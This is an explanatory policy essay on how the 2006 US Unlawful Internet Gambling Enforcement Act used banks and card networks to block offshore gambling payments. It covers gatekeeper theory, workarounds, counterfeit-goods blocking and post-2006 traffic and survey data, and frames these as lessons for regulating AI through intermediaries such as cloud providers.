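# Private intermediaries as enforcers of AI rules: lessons from payment blocking in online gambling

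## How card payments work and what the 2006 US law required

Commercial gambling on the internet began in the mid-1990s. By 2002, operators had set up about 1,800 sites outside the United States and reportedly got between 50 and 70 percent of their revenue from American customers, according to *Internet Gambling* (2002), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO). Many of the owners lived and banked where US courts could not reach them, so the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act (the 2006 Act), which became law on 13 October 2006, required banks and card networks to block the payments. People who write rules for artificial intelligence now face a similar choice, since a government's courts may be able to reach the firms that serve an AI developer or user but not the developer or user.

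An offshore operator is a gambling business that takes customers in a country where it has neither a base nor a licence. That country's government can indict the owners but cannot easily arrest them. However, the operator still needs services from firms with offices and licences there, and a regulator can give those firms orders. Such a firm is an intermediary, meaning that it serves a rule-breaker or the rule-breaker's customers without being the rule-breaker. Congress reasoned this way in the findings that open the 2006 Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* (2011). Congress said that traditional law enforcement was "often inadequate" against online gambling, especially across state or national borders, and that gamblers paid mainly through cards, wire transfers and other payment systems. Enforcement through intermediaries works best at a chokepoint, a service that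 many rule-breakers need and few firms supply, so that refusing it can stop them. It can fail through displacement, when blocked users move to another supplier or payment method. It can also do harm through overblocking, when a firm refuses lawful transactions or customers along with unlawful ones.

Later sections use three terms from AI. A cloud provider rents out computing power from its data centres, including the chips developers use to train and run large models. An API is an interface that lets software send requests to a model running on its provider's computers, so the provider can refuse a request or close an account. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without further permission from the developer.

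### One deposit, from card to casino

Suppose a gambler in Ohio wants to put $100 into an account at a casino site in Antigua. Her bank, called the issuer, gave her the card and approves or declines each charge. The casino's bank, called the acquirer, signed the casino up as a merchant and collects its card payments. The card network, Visa or Mastercard, writes the rules that both banks have accepted and runs the system that carries messages between them. Either bank may also hire a payment processor, a firm that passes payments between merchants and banks.

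A gambler depositing $100 types her card number into the casino's site. The casino sends an authorisation request to its acquirer or processor, the network carries the request to the issuer, and the issuer approves or declines it. If the issuer approves, the casino credits her account. The acquirer then submits the charge through the network, the issuer pays it, and the $100 appears on her card bill. In 2002, American Express and Discover instead each issued their own cards and signed up their own merchants, so one company dealt with both the cardholder and the merchant.

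On Visa and Mastercard, the issuer has to decide whether to block a bet, but it knows almost nothing about the merchant, only about the gambler. The casino knows what it is selling. The acquirer can know too, because it handled the casino's application, can visit the website and can watch the volume of charges. The network carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer, but GAO found that neither Visa nor Mastercard monitored how carefully acquirers screened their merchants.

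The issuer receives two codes in the authorisation request. One is the merchant category code, a four-digit number for the merchant's type of business; 7995 means gambling. The other marks the sale as electronic. Around 1998 Visa and Mastercard refined their systems so that the two codes together would identify an online gambling charge. An issuer can also recognise an individual merchant by its identification number, and two issuers told GAO that they had blocked merchants this way in egregious cases. But this works only if the bank has already learned by other means that the merchant is a casino. When the bank has never looked into a merchant, it can tell a bet from another online purchase only by the category code.

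The acquirer assigns that code, and an offshore casino's acquirer is normally a foreign bank in a country where online gambling may be legal. A casino whose charges keep failing has a motive to use a different code. Disguising a payment for a forbidden service as one for a permitted service is called transaction laundering, and banks were already complaining about it in 2002. The networks responded by pressuring acquirers. From November 2001, one network had its staff send dummy transactions to gambling sites and check which codes came back. It could fine the acquirer $25,000 for each merchant outlet that used the wrong codes, and within about a year it had imposed more than $100,000 in penalties on six acquirers.

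Card officials told GAO that code 7995 identifies a charge as gambling but doesn't show whether the bet is legal, which depends on whose law applies and where the cardholder is at the time. Even when merchants code charges honestly, an issuer that blocks on the code therefore blocks every charge under it, including legal bets. An American on holiday in a country with legal online casinos, for example, would find her card declined there too.

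Online payment providers such as PayPal added another intermediary between the gambler's bank and the casino. If the gambler paid PayPal with her card and PayPal paid the casino, her bank saw a charge from PayPal, and most providers did not code such charges to show what the money was for. Two-thirds of the gambling sites GAO surveyed in the summer of 2002 advertised PayPal. Some sites suggested a payment provider to customers whose cards had failed, and some offered a bonus for using one.

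### Blocking by choice before 2006

In 2002, no federal law required American banks to refuse gambling charges, but most of the large ones did. GAO interviewed eight issuers that together accounted for more than 80 percent of the purchase volume on US-issued Visa and Mastercard cards. All eight had policies of declining online gambling transactions, introduced between early 2000 and June 2002. Five blocked the transactions themselves, and the other three left it to a processor or the network. A trade association for small community banks believed that most of its members, perhaps all, blocked them too. American Express and Discover refused gambling merchants. Visa and Mastercard imposed no ban. They had member banks in countries where online gambling was legal and growing, and officials doubted that a worldwide membership would ever agree on one.

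The banks acted largely out of self-interest. They regarded gambling sites as prone to fraud and were unsure whether a court would make a customer pay a gambling debt. Some customers had refused to pay, arguing that the bank had helped them break the law. In one case, a bank sued a woman over her unpaid card bills and she countersued, saying it should not have let her gamble in a state where doing so was illegal. The case settled before trial, and the settlement required the gambling sites to pay her gambling debts to the banks that had issued her cards.

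Citibank, then the largest US card issuer with about 12 percent of the market, held out longer than its rivals. It resisted pressure to block online gambling payments until June 2002, when it settled with Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, according to the law firm Reed Smith Hall Dickler in *Citibank Promises To Block Online Gambling Credit Card Charges* (2002). The bank agreed to decline all online gambling transactions on its cards and to pay $400,000 to non-profit groups that counselled gamblers and their families. Spitzer had authority in only one state, but the agreement covered every Citibank card, CBS News reported in *Citibank Drops Its Poker Face*. A spokeswoman told the Associated Press (2002) that the bank wanted to ease the attorney general's concerns and that online gambling brought higher rates of card fraud and delinquency.

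The legal threat behind the settlement was untested. Out-Law News observed in *Leading credit card issuer agrees to block on-line gambling* that holding a card issuer liable for its customers' online bets was a new idea, and Spitzer's announcement mentioned no legal action, taken or threatened. A large bank still gave up the business, but it stood to lose little, given the fraud and bad debts it had described.

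It is harder to say how much this early blocking achieved. Some casino operators estimated that four in five card payment requests were failing. Analysts at the investment bank Bear Stearns expected the industry to keep growing in 2003, but thought the banks' policies could cut its growth from 43 to 20 percent and its worldwide revenue from a projected $5.0 billion to about $4.2 billion. About 85 percent of the sites in GAO's survey still advertised Mastercard, and a similar share advertised Visa. Some payments were also moving to PayPal. Its business with gambling merchants, who numbered 260 by then, had grown as card issuers blocked direct payments, Spitzer said in the Associated Press report *New York Online Gambling Case Settled* (2002).

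### What Congress enacted

Congress passed the 2006 Act as one title of a law on port security. Its central provision, section 5363 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, bars anyone "engaged in the business of betting or wagering" from knowingly accepting credit, an electronic transfer, a cheque or a similar payment in connection with another person's unlawful internet gambling. The penalty is a fine, up to five years in prison, or both, according to Doyle and Yeh's (2009) Congressional Research Service report, *Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act and Its Implementing Regulations*. The gambler commits no offence under this section by paying. Banks, card networks and internet companies going about their normal activities do not count as being in the betting business. Their duties come from a separate section, which required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules for them.

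Congress defined "unlawful Internet gambling" as a bet that uses the internet at least in part and breaks any applicable federal or state law in the place where someone makes or receives it. It also specified that the Act changed no existing gambling law. A bank therefore had to know the rest of American gambling law to tell whether a payment was banned, and that law was unsettled. The main federal statute, the Wire Act of 1961, bars gambling businesses from taking certain bets over interstate or international wires. The Justice Department interpreted it as covering all kinds of gambling, while some courts limited it to sports betting. State laws ranged from Utah's complete prohibition to Nevada's legal casinos.

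The Act left unclear, for example, whether it covered poker. It covers staking money on "a game subject to chance", and about 50 people and companies wrote to the regulators, mostly to argue that poker was a game of skill. The regulators declined to decide whether any particular game was subject to chance. They pointed out, however, that Congress had written "predominantly subject to chance" in the clause on lotteries and left out "predominantly" in the clause on games, so a game could qualify even if chance was a significant factor but not the main one.

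An association of gambling companies asked the courts to strike the Act down as too vague, but the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit refused in September 2009. Doyle and Yeh quote the court's holding that the Act "itself does not make any gambling activity illegal", and the court found that any vagueness lay in the underlying state laws. The ruling answered the constitutional objection but did not help compliance officers decide whether a particular merchant's business was illegal.

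Congress did exempt some activities by name:

- **Horse racing.** Anything that the Interstate Horseracing Act of 1978 allows is outside the ban. The Justice Department and parts of the racing industry disagreed about how far that older law protected online bets across state lines, and Congress stated that it was not resolving the dispute.
- **Gambling within one state.** A bet is exempt if it begins and ends in a single state whose law expressly authorises it, and if that state requires checks on age and location and proper data security. A parallel exemption covers tribal lands.
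- **Fantasy sports.** A contest is exempt if the organiser fixes the prizes in advance, regardless of the number of entrants or the fees they pay, and if results reflect skill and depend mainly on the accumulated statistics of individual athletes over several real events. It may not turn on the score or performance of any real team or combination of teams, or solely on one athlete's performance in a single event.

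Merchant category codes don't record any of these distinctions. A licensed horse-betting service in the United States and an unlicensed casino in Antigua could both reach the issuer under code 7995.

Congress protected the firms that would have to act on such a coarse signal. Under section 5364(d), a firm that refuses a payment "shall not be liable to any party" in any of three situations: the payment was for unlawful gambling, the firm reasonably believed that it was, or the firm was following its payment system's procedures to try to comply. The third is the broadest. If a network's procedure is to decline everything coded 7995, an issuer that follows it and declines a lawful racing bet has a defence, even if it never considered that particular bet.

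The law did much less for lawful merchants. Congress instructed the regulators to make sure that their rules did not block the exempt kinds of gambling, and racing and lottery groups asked for more, including a separate merchant code for lawful bets. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve responded in *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2008), the Federal Register notice containing their final rule. They concluded that they had no power to make a bank accept any line of business, and that new codes were a commercial decision for the networks. The rule provides only that it does not require firms to block exempt gambling. A bank could still refuse all exempt gambling at little cost to itself, and Mastercard had already told the regulators that issuers of significant numbers of cards routinely did so.

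The Act also lets the US attorney general and state attorneys general ask a federal court for an order to stop a forbidden payment. An order against an internet service can only require it to remove or disable a specified site or link on a server it controls. The court may not require the service to monitor its users, whereas payment firms have a standing duty to look for violations.

### Regulation GG

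The Treasury and the Federal Reserve had 270 days, until July 2007, to write the rules. They published a proposal that October, received about 225 comments, and issued the final rule, known as Regulation GG, in November 2008. It covers five payment systems: card systems, wire transfers, cheque collection, money-transmitting businesses, and the automated clearing house, which handles direct debits and similar transfers between American bank accounts.

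A firm with duties under the rule must have written policies and procedures "reasonably designed" to identify and block, or otherwise prevent, unlawful gambling payments. A forbidden payment that goes through does not by itself put the firm in breach, so a bank examiner would look at the firm's procedures more than its results. The regulators gave examples of procedures they would accept, left firms free to design others, and allowed a bank to rely on a written statement from its card network that the network's procedures complied.

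For cards, the regulators expected coding to be the "method of choice" for the vast majority of firms. An acceptable system attaches codes to each authorisation request so that the network or the issuer can decline it, tests for wrong codes, and monitors for suspicious payment volumes. The alternative was for the acquirer to investigate its merchants. The regulators recognised that this would seldom work for internet gambling, because most gambling businesses that took cards did so through acquirers outside the United States, which were not subject to the rule and probably would not investigate. The rule therefore made code-based blocking, which issuers had already adopted voluntarily, the standard way to comply, although the codes remained a weak signal.

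Wires, cheques and clearing-house transfers carry no such codes, and the regulators exempted nearly all the firms that handle them. In most cases the duty falls only on the firm whose customer is the gambling business. That firm must run a know-your-customer check, which establishes who a customer is and often who owns or controls it. Under the rule's model procedure, a bank opening an account for a business first judges whether there is more than a minimal risk that the business runs online gambling. If there is, the bank asks the business to certify that it does not. A business that does run online gambling must produce either a state or tribal licence or a lawyer's reasoned opinion that it is lawful. In both cases it must also provide an outside certificate that its systems keep it within legal limits. This shifted the burden of proof from the bank to the gambling company, as the National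 Football League, other sports bodies and some members of Congress had suggested.

The design works well for a gambling business that banks in the United States. But if the gambler in Ohio sends her $100 by wire, the only bank with a duty to stop it is the casino's own, which receives the money. That bank is in Antigua, and the rule applies only to offices in the United States, so nobody handling her transfer has to block it. The regulators openly accepted this because they could find no "reasonably practical steps" for the sending bank to take. A wire does not normally carry information about its purpose, and a customer could lie if her bank asked. When a foreign bank sends a cheque or a direct debit to an American bank for collection, the American bank has to act only after a government body has told it that unlawful payments came through, and a letter to the foreign bank is then enough.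 Among money-transmitting businesses, narrower coverage and new exemptions cut the estimated number of affected firms from 253,208 to 16.

Banks had asked for a simpler system based on a government list of unlawful gambling sites. About 40 comments discussed the idea and some 35 favoured it, but the regulators refused. To list a company, they would first have had to rule on state gambling laws that other authorities write and enforce, and those authorities might disagree. They also doubted that a list would stop many payments, because gambling sites could have customers pay an individual or a differently named company and could change those details quickly, and the machines that clear cheques do not read the payee's name. These were good reasons, but the refusal left private firms to make a legal judgement that the government was unwilling to make itself.

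The timetable slipped for the same reason. The final rule took effect on 19 January 2009, and firms had until 1 December 2009 to comply. In September 2009, three gambling bodies, representing poker players, thoroughbred racing and greyhound tracks, petitioned for another twelve months. Wells Fargo, the American Bankers Association and several members of Congress backed them, and many of the supporters complained that nobody could tell what "unlawful Internet gambling" meant. The regulators acknowledged the problem in the Federal Register's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2009) and extended the deadline by six months, to 1 June 2010. The criminal ban on gambling businesses had applied since October 2006, but banks had no legal duty to have blocking procedures for more than three and a half years after that. Any changes in American online gambling during that period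 therefore came from the ban itself or from blocking that payment firms did voluntarily.

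## When theory expects intermediaries to stop offshore wrongdoers

Congress expected banks to stop gambling businesses that American courts could not reach. Legal scholars had been asking since the 1980s when such an expectation is reasonable. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) considered when the law should penalise private parties who neither commit an offence nor gain most from it, but could disrupt it by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. He called this "gatekeeper liability". He was thinking mostly of lawyers and accountants, who can often stop a client's fraud by declining to work on it.

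Kraakman did not think gatekeepers were always worth having. He set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to the internet:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters it.
- Private firms have too little reason of their own to stop it.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers are available.
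- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

He also counted the costs to innocent third parties, since policing duties can sour a gatekeeper's dealings with everyone else.

Offshore gambling in 2006 only partly met these conditions. American penalties did not deter owners who lived abroad, but Britain wanted to license and regulate online gambling and did not share the American view of how serious the misconduct was. Private motives to block payments already existed, since the largest card issuers were declining gambling charges to avoid fraud and bad debts. A law could only add the banks that had held out and keep the others from changing their minds. Reliability was the most doubtful condition. Kraakman requires a gatekeeper to succeed even when wrongdoers have alternatives, and a casino whose charges failed could change its merchant code or send customers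 to another payment provider.

Kraakman also distinguished between a bouncer, who turns people away on a simple test, and a chaperone, who knows a client well enough to monitor and influence what the client does. An issuer that declines every charge coded 7995 acts as a bouncer. Telling a lawful bet from an unlawful one takes a chaperone's knowledge of the merchant. The casino's foreign acquirer might have that knowledge, but American law could bind mainly the American issuers, which lack it.

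### Why payment firms looked like the right target

Mann and Belzley (2005), in *The promise of Internet intermediary liability*, argued that the internet had strengthened the case for gatekeepers. They wanted legislators to consider whether an intermediary was the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, rather than whether it was to blame. They said online intermediaries were now more likely to be that party because the firms that handled large classes of transactions were easy to identify, monitoring users had become cheaper, and anonymity had made the users themselves harder to pursue.

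Payment firms seemed to fit this theory especially well. About 80 percent of online transactions used a credit or debit card, and most of those went through Visa or Mastercard, according to figures that *Internet Payment Blockades* (Bridy, 2015) takes from Mann and Belzley's article. Mann and Belzley reasoned that in such a concentrated market, a casino that lost its card payments would struggle to find another way to collect money. In an email that the journalist Declan McCullagh circulated on his mailing list under the heading *How to regulate the Net* (2005), Belzley said more bluntly that he expected liability for firms such as payment intermediaries to be the most effective way to end some kinds of illegal conduct online.

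The article was more cautious. It endorsed no scheme, because every scheme would burden innocent users, and it warned that regulation would achieve less where people could deal with each other directly over peer-to-peer networks. It described three possible duties for intermediaries: to pay damages, to remove material after a notice, or to refuse transactions with parties on a "hot list". A hot list would have suited gambling, since a bank can follow one without deciding any question of gambling law, but the Treasury and the Federal Reserve rejected that option in 2008.

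### Whether the cheapest enforcer should have the job

MacCarthy (2010), in *What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters*, disputed the idea that whoever can enforce most cheaply should automatically have to do so. He had been Visa's senior vice president for public policy and had explained its gambling codes to Congress in 2001, so he knew how blocking worked but also had an interest in who should pay for it. He pointed out that spending more on enforcement almost always achieves something, so even the cheapest enforcer may spend more than the harm it prevents is worth. He proposed three tests instead: market failure, costs and benefits, and fairness.

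The market-failure test is whether the parties could solve the problem without a new law. MacCarthy argued that a victim who can easily bargain with the intermediary will pay for as much enforcement as is worthwhile. The jeweller Tiffany wanted eBay to screen sellers for counterfeits, but after years of talks the two companies had not agreed on terms. MacCarthy took this as a sign that screening would have cost more than Tiffany thought it was worth, but conceded in a footnote that a company in Tiffany's position might instead hold out in the hope that a court will make the intermediary do the work for free.

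Illegal gambling has no injured party like Tiffany to bargain with Visa, because the customer wants the transaction to go through and the people whom gambling harms are too scattered. State attorneys general came closest to playing that role, and MacCarthy thought they could have extended their voluntary agreements with banks to more institutions and states without legislation. The Citibank settlement gives his view some support, since pressure from one state changed the bank's policy on all its cards.

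On benefits, MacCarthy cited an estimate that British online gambling companies lost $7.6 billion in stock market value shortly after the 2006 Act became law. He predicted that blocking would largely eliminate online gambling by customers of American financial institutions. The fall in share prices is weak evidence for this prediction. It shows that investors expected the listed companies to lose American revenue, but the customers might have moved to unlisted companies.

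He described the costs in more detail. Network staff had to run test transactions by hand to expose false codes, he said, and they could never stop, because merchants would go back to disguising their charges. He also counted damage to trade relations as a cost. The World Trade Organization had ruled against the United States because a US racing law let domestic firms take online bets that foreign firms could not.

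MacCarthy also worried that other governments would impose similar orders. If France ordered its banks to stop French customers from buying Nazi memorabilia, which French law prohibits, the networks would have to search the web for sellers and make test purchases from each of them, because no merchant category code is that specific. Gambling was unusually easy because the networks had already created a code for it.

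Even in that easy case, the code showed only the type of business. Mann and Belzley had thought overblocking was less of a danger in gambling than in file-sharing, because nearly all the traffic at many gambling sites was probably illegal. MacCarthy replied that it was difficult to decide which sites were illegal, and that payment firms avoided the question by blocking lawful bets as well. He saw more promise in a bill from Congressman Barney Frank under which the Treasury would license gambling sites. Banks could then pay licensed sites without risk but would still have to refuse payments to the rest.

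MacCarthy argued that card networks were too passive to fairly bear responsibility, since they earned no more from a bet than from any other purchase. Judge Alex Kozinski took the opposite view in his dissent in a copyright case against Visa. In a passage MacCarthy quotes, he wrote that financial institutions that collect money for sellers of stolen goods profit from making piracy possible. Evidence on whether blocking works cannot settle their disagreement about how much involvement makes a firm responsible.

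### Workarounds and the displacement arithmetic

Bridy tested the case for payment blocking by looking at what merchants do after they lose card payments. AllofMP3.com, a Russian site, sold music downloads for 10 to 20 cents a song without the record labels' permission. In 2006 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing its payments at the recording industry's request. Vouchers for the site soon appeared on eBay at £10 each, which let buyers pay through Visa and Mastercard again. The vouchers brought in tens of thousands of pounds before London police ended the scheme.

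That was a small sum for a site with a reported 5.5 million subscribers, and AllofMP3.com later closed. Russia had also changed its copyright law under American pressure, so the closure can't be attributed to the payment block alone. Still, the vouchers failed partly because the alleged seller was in Britain, where the police could find him. In 2015, Bridy considered Bitcoin a more durable workaround because its users pay each other without a bank or card network, but she was unsure whether it would become mainstream.

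A simple formula shows how much such workarounds matter. Let *b* be the share of use that the intermediaries block and *d* the share of that blocked use which moves to another supplier or payment method. Then:

**Net reduction = *b* × (1 − *d*)**

In an invented example, Americans place 100 online bets a day and banks block the payments for 60 of them. Gamblers find another way to pay for half of the blocked bets, so 30 go ahead anyway. The net reduction in gambling is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, or 30 percent. If they had found another way to pay for nine in ten of the blocked bets, the reduction would have been only 6 percent.

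A bank's records of declined charges can help estimate *b* but not *d*, because the bank doesn't see what the customer does next. The formula also measures use, not harm. A gambler who moves from a well-run site to a dishonest one counts as displaced, though she is now worse off than before the block.

The 2002 figures in the previous section allow a rough estimate of the displacement rate. Bear Stearns thought blocking could reduce the industry's projected revenue from $5.0 billion to $4.2 billion, a loss of 16 percent. If Americans supplied between 50 and 70 percent of revenue and the whole loss came from them, their spending would have fallen by 23 to 32 percent. Casino operators estimated that four in five card requests were failing. Using 80 percent for *b* gives a displacement rate of between 60 and 71 percent. That is probably too high, because some gamblers never paid by card and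 others tried a refused card several times, so the true share of blocked use was likely below 80 percent. The revenue figures were also forecasts. Even so, the two estimates are hard to reconcile unless many of the gamblers whose cards failed found another way to pay.

### Counterfeit goods as a test

Payment blocking has a better record against online sellers of counterfeits. Like offshore casinos, these sellers often operate abroad, sell to Americans and depend on card payments. Damon McCoy and colleagues studied their payments in *Priceless* (2012), an analysis of goods sold through spam and other abusive advertising. In passages that Bridy quotes, they explain that a seller can replace a suspended web address within minutes for a few dollars. But if its bank closes its account, it may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars in "holdback", the sales revenue that the bank keeps in reserve,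 and spend weeks looking for another bank. Few acquiring banks accept such risky merchants. McCoy and colleagues concluded that payments were an attractive place to intervene.

Having few acquirers helps only if someone can find out which one serves a given seller. Brand owners took on that job. Under pressure from the White House, the main payment companies agreed on a procedure with copyright and trademark owners in 2011. The International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, a trade association, opened an online portal to run it in January 2012. A brand owner reports a website and supplies evidence that the site sells fakes and accepts a particular card. Someone then tries to buy from the site with a valid card set to decline, which lets the card network identify the site's merchant account. On the Visa and Mastercard networks, the acquirer then investigates and usually closes the account.

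In gambling, sellers got past issuers by putting false codes on their charges. A test purchase avoids this problem because a seller cannot hide its merchant account from someone posing as a customer. The complaint also reaches the acquirer, which can close the account, whereas an issuer can only decline one charge at a time. The brand owner can usually recognise its own goods, and it has a reason to keep looking for fakes because each one may lose it a sale. Members paid $6,000 a year for access to the portal, plus $3,900 for set-up and maintenance.

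The coalition reported that by 2013 it had identified 26,000 payment channels on 7,500 accused websites, and more than 2,100 merchant accounts had been closed. These figures measure enforcement activity, not how many fakes people stopped buying or how many sellers came back under another name, so they can't give a value for *d*.

No company in online gambling had both the knowledge and the motive that a brand owner has. Network staff made the test transactions, and the acquirer then had to correct the casino's code, after which the casino could keep taking bets from countries where they were legal. Employers who have to check their workers' immigration status pose a similar problem. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, a 2006 law article, calls the effort to use them as gatekeepers a chronic failure and proposes rewarding victims, informants and others for monitoring whether employers comply.

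The counterfeit procedure gains speed by giving merchants less protection than a court would. Bridy objects that an accused merchant has to prove its innocence, whereas in court the brand owner would have to prove its case. A merchant can ask for a "prompt review", but only from the payment company that imposed the penalty, and the agreement sets no standard for the review. Even if the merchant produces credible evidence that its business is lawful, the payment company can ask the brand owner to cover the cost of any dispute and then cut the merchant off. Bridy concludes that payment companies have a strong incentive to overblock, especially since large brand owners are also valuable customers, and she recommends review by a neutral third party.

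No merchant had disputed a complaint through the portal by October 2012. That could mean that the complaints were accurate, or that foreign sellers saw no point in appealing to the firm that had dropped them. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, similarly criticises traditional theory, arguing that scholars following Kraakman treat the people subject to gatekeepers' control as sources of misconduct and pay little attention to their rights.

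### Five conditions to test

Taken together, the theory and the counterfeit trade suggest that intermediaries can stop an offshore wrongdoer when five things are true:

1. Few firms supply the service, and the regulator or a card network can make them act.
2. Those firms can see the violation in information they already hold, or someone can expose it cheaply, as brand owners do with test purchases.
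3. Substitutes cost the wrongdoer or its customers enough money, time or risk that most of the blocked use stops.
4. The intermediary gains from blocking, or someone who does gain is in a position to check its work.
5. The law draws a clear line, preferably with a list or a licence, so that a firm can refuse unlawful business without also refusing lawful customers.

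## Traffic, survey and revenue data on US online gambling after 2006

After 2006, market analysts and researchers measured American online gambling through web traffic, surveys of young people, counts of poker players and revenue estimates. The figures changed a great deal, but it is hard to tell which changes came from blocked payments, and the sharpest early fall came before any payment rule existed.

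### The listed companies leave

Online gambling brought in about $13 billion worldwide in 2005, half of it from Americans, according to PartyGaming's annual report, cited in *Risky Business* (Laffey 2008). PartyGaming, which ran the poker site PartyPoker, was one of 14 companies involved in American online gambling that had listed on the London Stock Exchange since 2001, including suppliers of software and payment services. PartyGaming earned 71 percent of its revenue in the United States, Sportingbet 57 percent and BetOnSports 95 percent.

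Congress passed the 2006 Act on Saturday, 30 September. On Monday, when trading reopened, PartyGaming lost 58 percent of its value. The Independent reported that its shares fell to 45p, that Sportingbet lost two-thirds of its value and that 888, a casino company, lost 26 percent. PartyGaming and 888 planned to stop taking American bets as soon as the president signed the bill. Mitch Garber, PartyGaming's chief executive, said the law would make it "practically impossible" to give US customers access to its sites. 888 (2006) warned in a stock exchange announcement that leaving would hurt its results for that year and beyond.

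Regulation GG was still two years away, so it cannot have driven these companies out. Laffey argues that a company could not keep its London listing while serving customers whom Congress had so clearly put off limits. Before the vote, companies could argue that American law was uncertain. Afterwards the listed ones left, while many privately owned ones announced that they would stay. Private ownership had protected operators before. Jay Cohen, a founder of the Antiguan bookmaker World Sports Exchange, returned to the United States to fight charges under the Wire Act and spent two years in jail, but his company was still taking bets nearly a decade after prosecutors charged him.

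The stock exchange therefore worked as a chokepoint, though Congress had not planned to use it as one. It could not stop an operator from doing business, but the largest operators valued their listings enough to give up more than half their revenue. Their combined market value fell from £9.5 billion at the end of June 2006 to about £3 billion a year later. The Act did not cause all of that loss. American police had arrested executives of two of the companies during the summer, and Sportingbet's value had already fallen from £1.65 billion in June to about £750 million just before the vote, judging by The Independent's figures.

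### Where PartyPoker's visitors went

Two firms that estimate web audiences, Nielsen//NetRatings and Comscore, tracked American visits to gambling sites after the 2006 law. MediaPost's *President Signs Bill; Internet Gambling Folds in Half* gave Nielsen's figures for individual sites. PartyPoker.com had 7.48 million American visitors in September 2006 and 2.50 million in October, a fall of 67 percent. Over the same month, American visitors fell by 18 percent at PokerStars, a privately owned rival that still accepted them, and rose by 42 percent at Full Tilt Poker, also privately owned, but from only 439,000.

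These figures give a rough first measure of displacement. PartyPoker lost 4,973,000 visitors. Among the other sites with figures for both months, only three grew: Full Tilt by 184,000, Bodog by 29,000 and Absolute Poker by 10,000. Even if all 223,000 of these additional visitors came from PartyPoker, they would account for only 4.5 percent of its loss.

Nielsen counted unique visitors, so someone who opened a page once counted the same as someone who played every night. Its data therefore don't show that 95 percent of the gambling stopped. In *The Online Poker Database of the University of Hamburg (OPD-UHH)*, Fiedler (2012) presented six months of records from 4.6 million poker accounts. Half of the accounts were used for less than five hours of play in total, while the busiest 5 percent were each used for more than 110. If those few heavy players had moved from PartyPoker to Full Tilt, much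 of the money would have moved with them, but the visitor counts would barely have changed. A regular who already had a PokerStars account could also have shifted all his play there without adding a new visitor.

September was also a poor baseline. PartyPoker's American audience in October 2006, the month the Act became law, was still 4 percent larger than the 2.41 million visitors it had a year earlier. Comscore's *TV, Sports and News Sites Experience Gains in September* (2006) put PartyGaming's American audience at 10.9 million in September, 75 percent more than in August, and Sportingbet's at nearly three times its August level. The football season had just begun and probably brought in many visitors who bet little.

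The size of the drop depends considerably on the sites and baseline chosen. Nielsen found a 56 percent drop in October across ten popular sites. Comscore (2006) found a 27 percent drop across its whole online gambling category, from 27.4 million visitors to about 20 million. Compared with August, when the category had 23.5 million visitors, the October drop was about 15 percent.

The larger decline came over the following months. The category was down to 12.5 million visitors by June 2007, according to Comscore's *School Vacation Spurs Traffic Increase to Online Gaming Sites* (2007). Comscore also reported that between May and June 2007 visits rose by 17 percent at PokerStars, 16 percent at UltimateBet and 10 percent at Full Tilt, which it linked to the approaching World Series of Poker. Laffey cites this release as evidence that many customers soon switched to private operators, but the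 increases are weak evidence of where PartyPoker's customers had gone eight months earlier.

Later counts give better evidence of displacement. In October 2010, Full Tilt had 4.7 million American visitors, UB.com (the former UltimateBet) 1.8 million and Absolute Poker 1.6 million, according to Comscore (2010). With PokerStars' 2.5 million, the total was 10.6 million, close to PartyGaming's 10.9 million in September 2006. The total overstates the recovery because it double-counts people who visited two sites. Still, the private poker sites had clearly replaced much of PartyGaming's American traffic, over years rather than weeks.

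The category as a whole did not recover in the same way. It had 15.0 million visitors in September 2010, down from 27.4 million in September 2006, and its share of American internet users fell from 16 percent to 7 percent. In October 2010 it had 32.0 million visitors. The leading sites cannot account for this increase of 17 million, since Full Tilt gained only about half a million. Comscore was changing how it measured audiences at the time, which may explain part of the increase. Because the series more than doubled in a month without an obvious cause, it is a poor guide to the law's effect.

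### What young people told the Annenberg surveys

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they rely on people's own reports of what they did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania had surveyed Americans aged 14 to 22 about gambling since 2002. Its releases mix weekly figures with monthly ones, and figures for college-age men with those for all young males, so the table separates them. The 2006 figures predate any effect of the Act, since the center's *More Than 1 Million Young People Use Internet Gambling Sites Each Month* (2006) came out two days after Congress passed it.

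| Group and activity | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–22, internet gambling weekly | 2.3% | 5.8% | 1.5% | about 3% | about 3% |
| Men 18–22, internet gambling monthly | – | about 8% | – | 4.4% | 16.0% |
| Males 14–22, internet gambling weekly | – | – | 1.1% | 1.7% | – |
| Males 14–22, internet gambling monthly | – | – | 2.4% | 3.3% | – |
| Men 18–22, playing cards for money weekly | – | 16.3% | 4.4% | – | – |

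Annenberg describes the weekly figures of 5.8 and 1.5 percent as covering "college-age youth", but they almost certainly cover only men. If so, the 2007 rates for men aged 18 to 22 and boys aged 14 to 17 average out to the 1.1 percent that Annenberg gives for all young males. The monthly figure for 2006 is inferred by dividing Annenberg's estimate of 850,000 men aged 18 to 22 who gambled online each month that year by a population of about 10.6 million such men, which its projections for 2010 imply.

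The first result after the Act came from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Card Playing Down Among College-Age Youth; Internet Gambling Also Declines* (2007), which reported that weekly internet gambling among college-age men had fallen by about three-quarters in a year, a statistically significant drop. Dan Romer, who directed the survey, thought this showed that the law had achieved "its intended effect", but added that the effect might not last.

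In the same release, Romer gave another explanation: the poker fad had peaked. The share of college-age men who played cards for money every week fell by 73 percent, from 16.3 to 4.4 percent, while weekly internet gambling fell by 74 percent. In-person poker doesn't require a bank to approve payments. Even if the card-play measure included online games, the fall of 4.3 percentage points in weekly internet gambling could account for little more than a third of the 11.9-point fall in card play.

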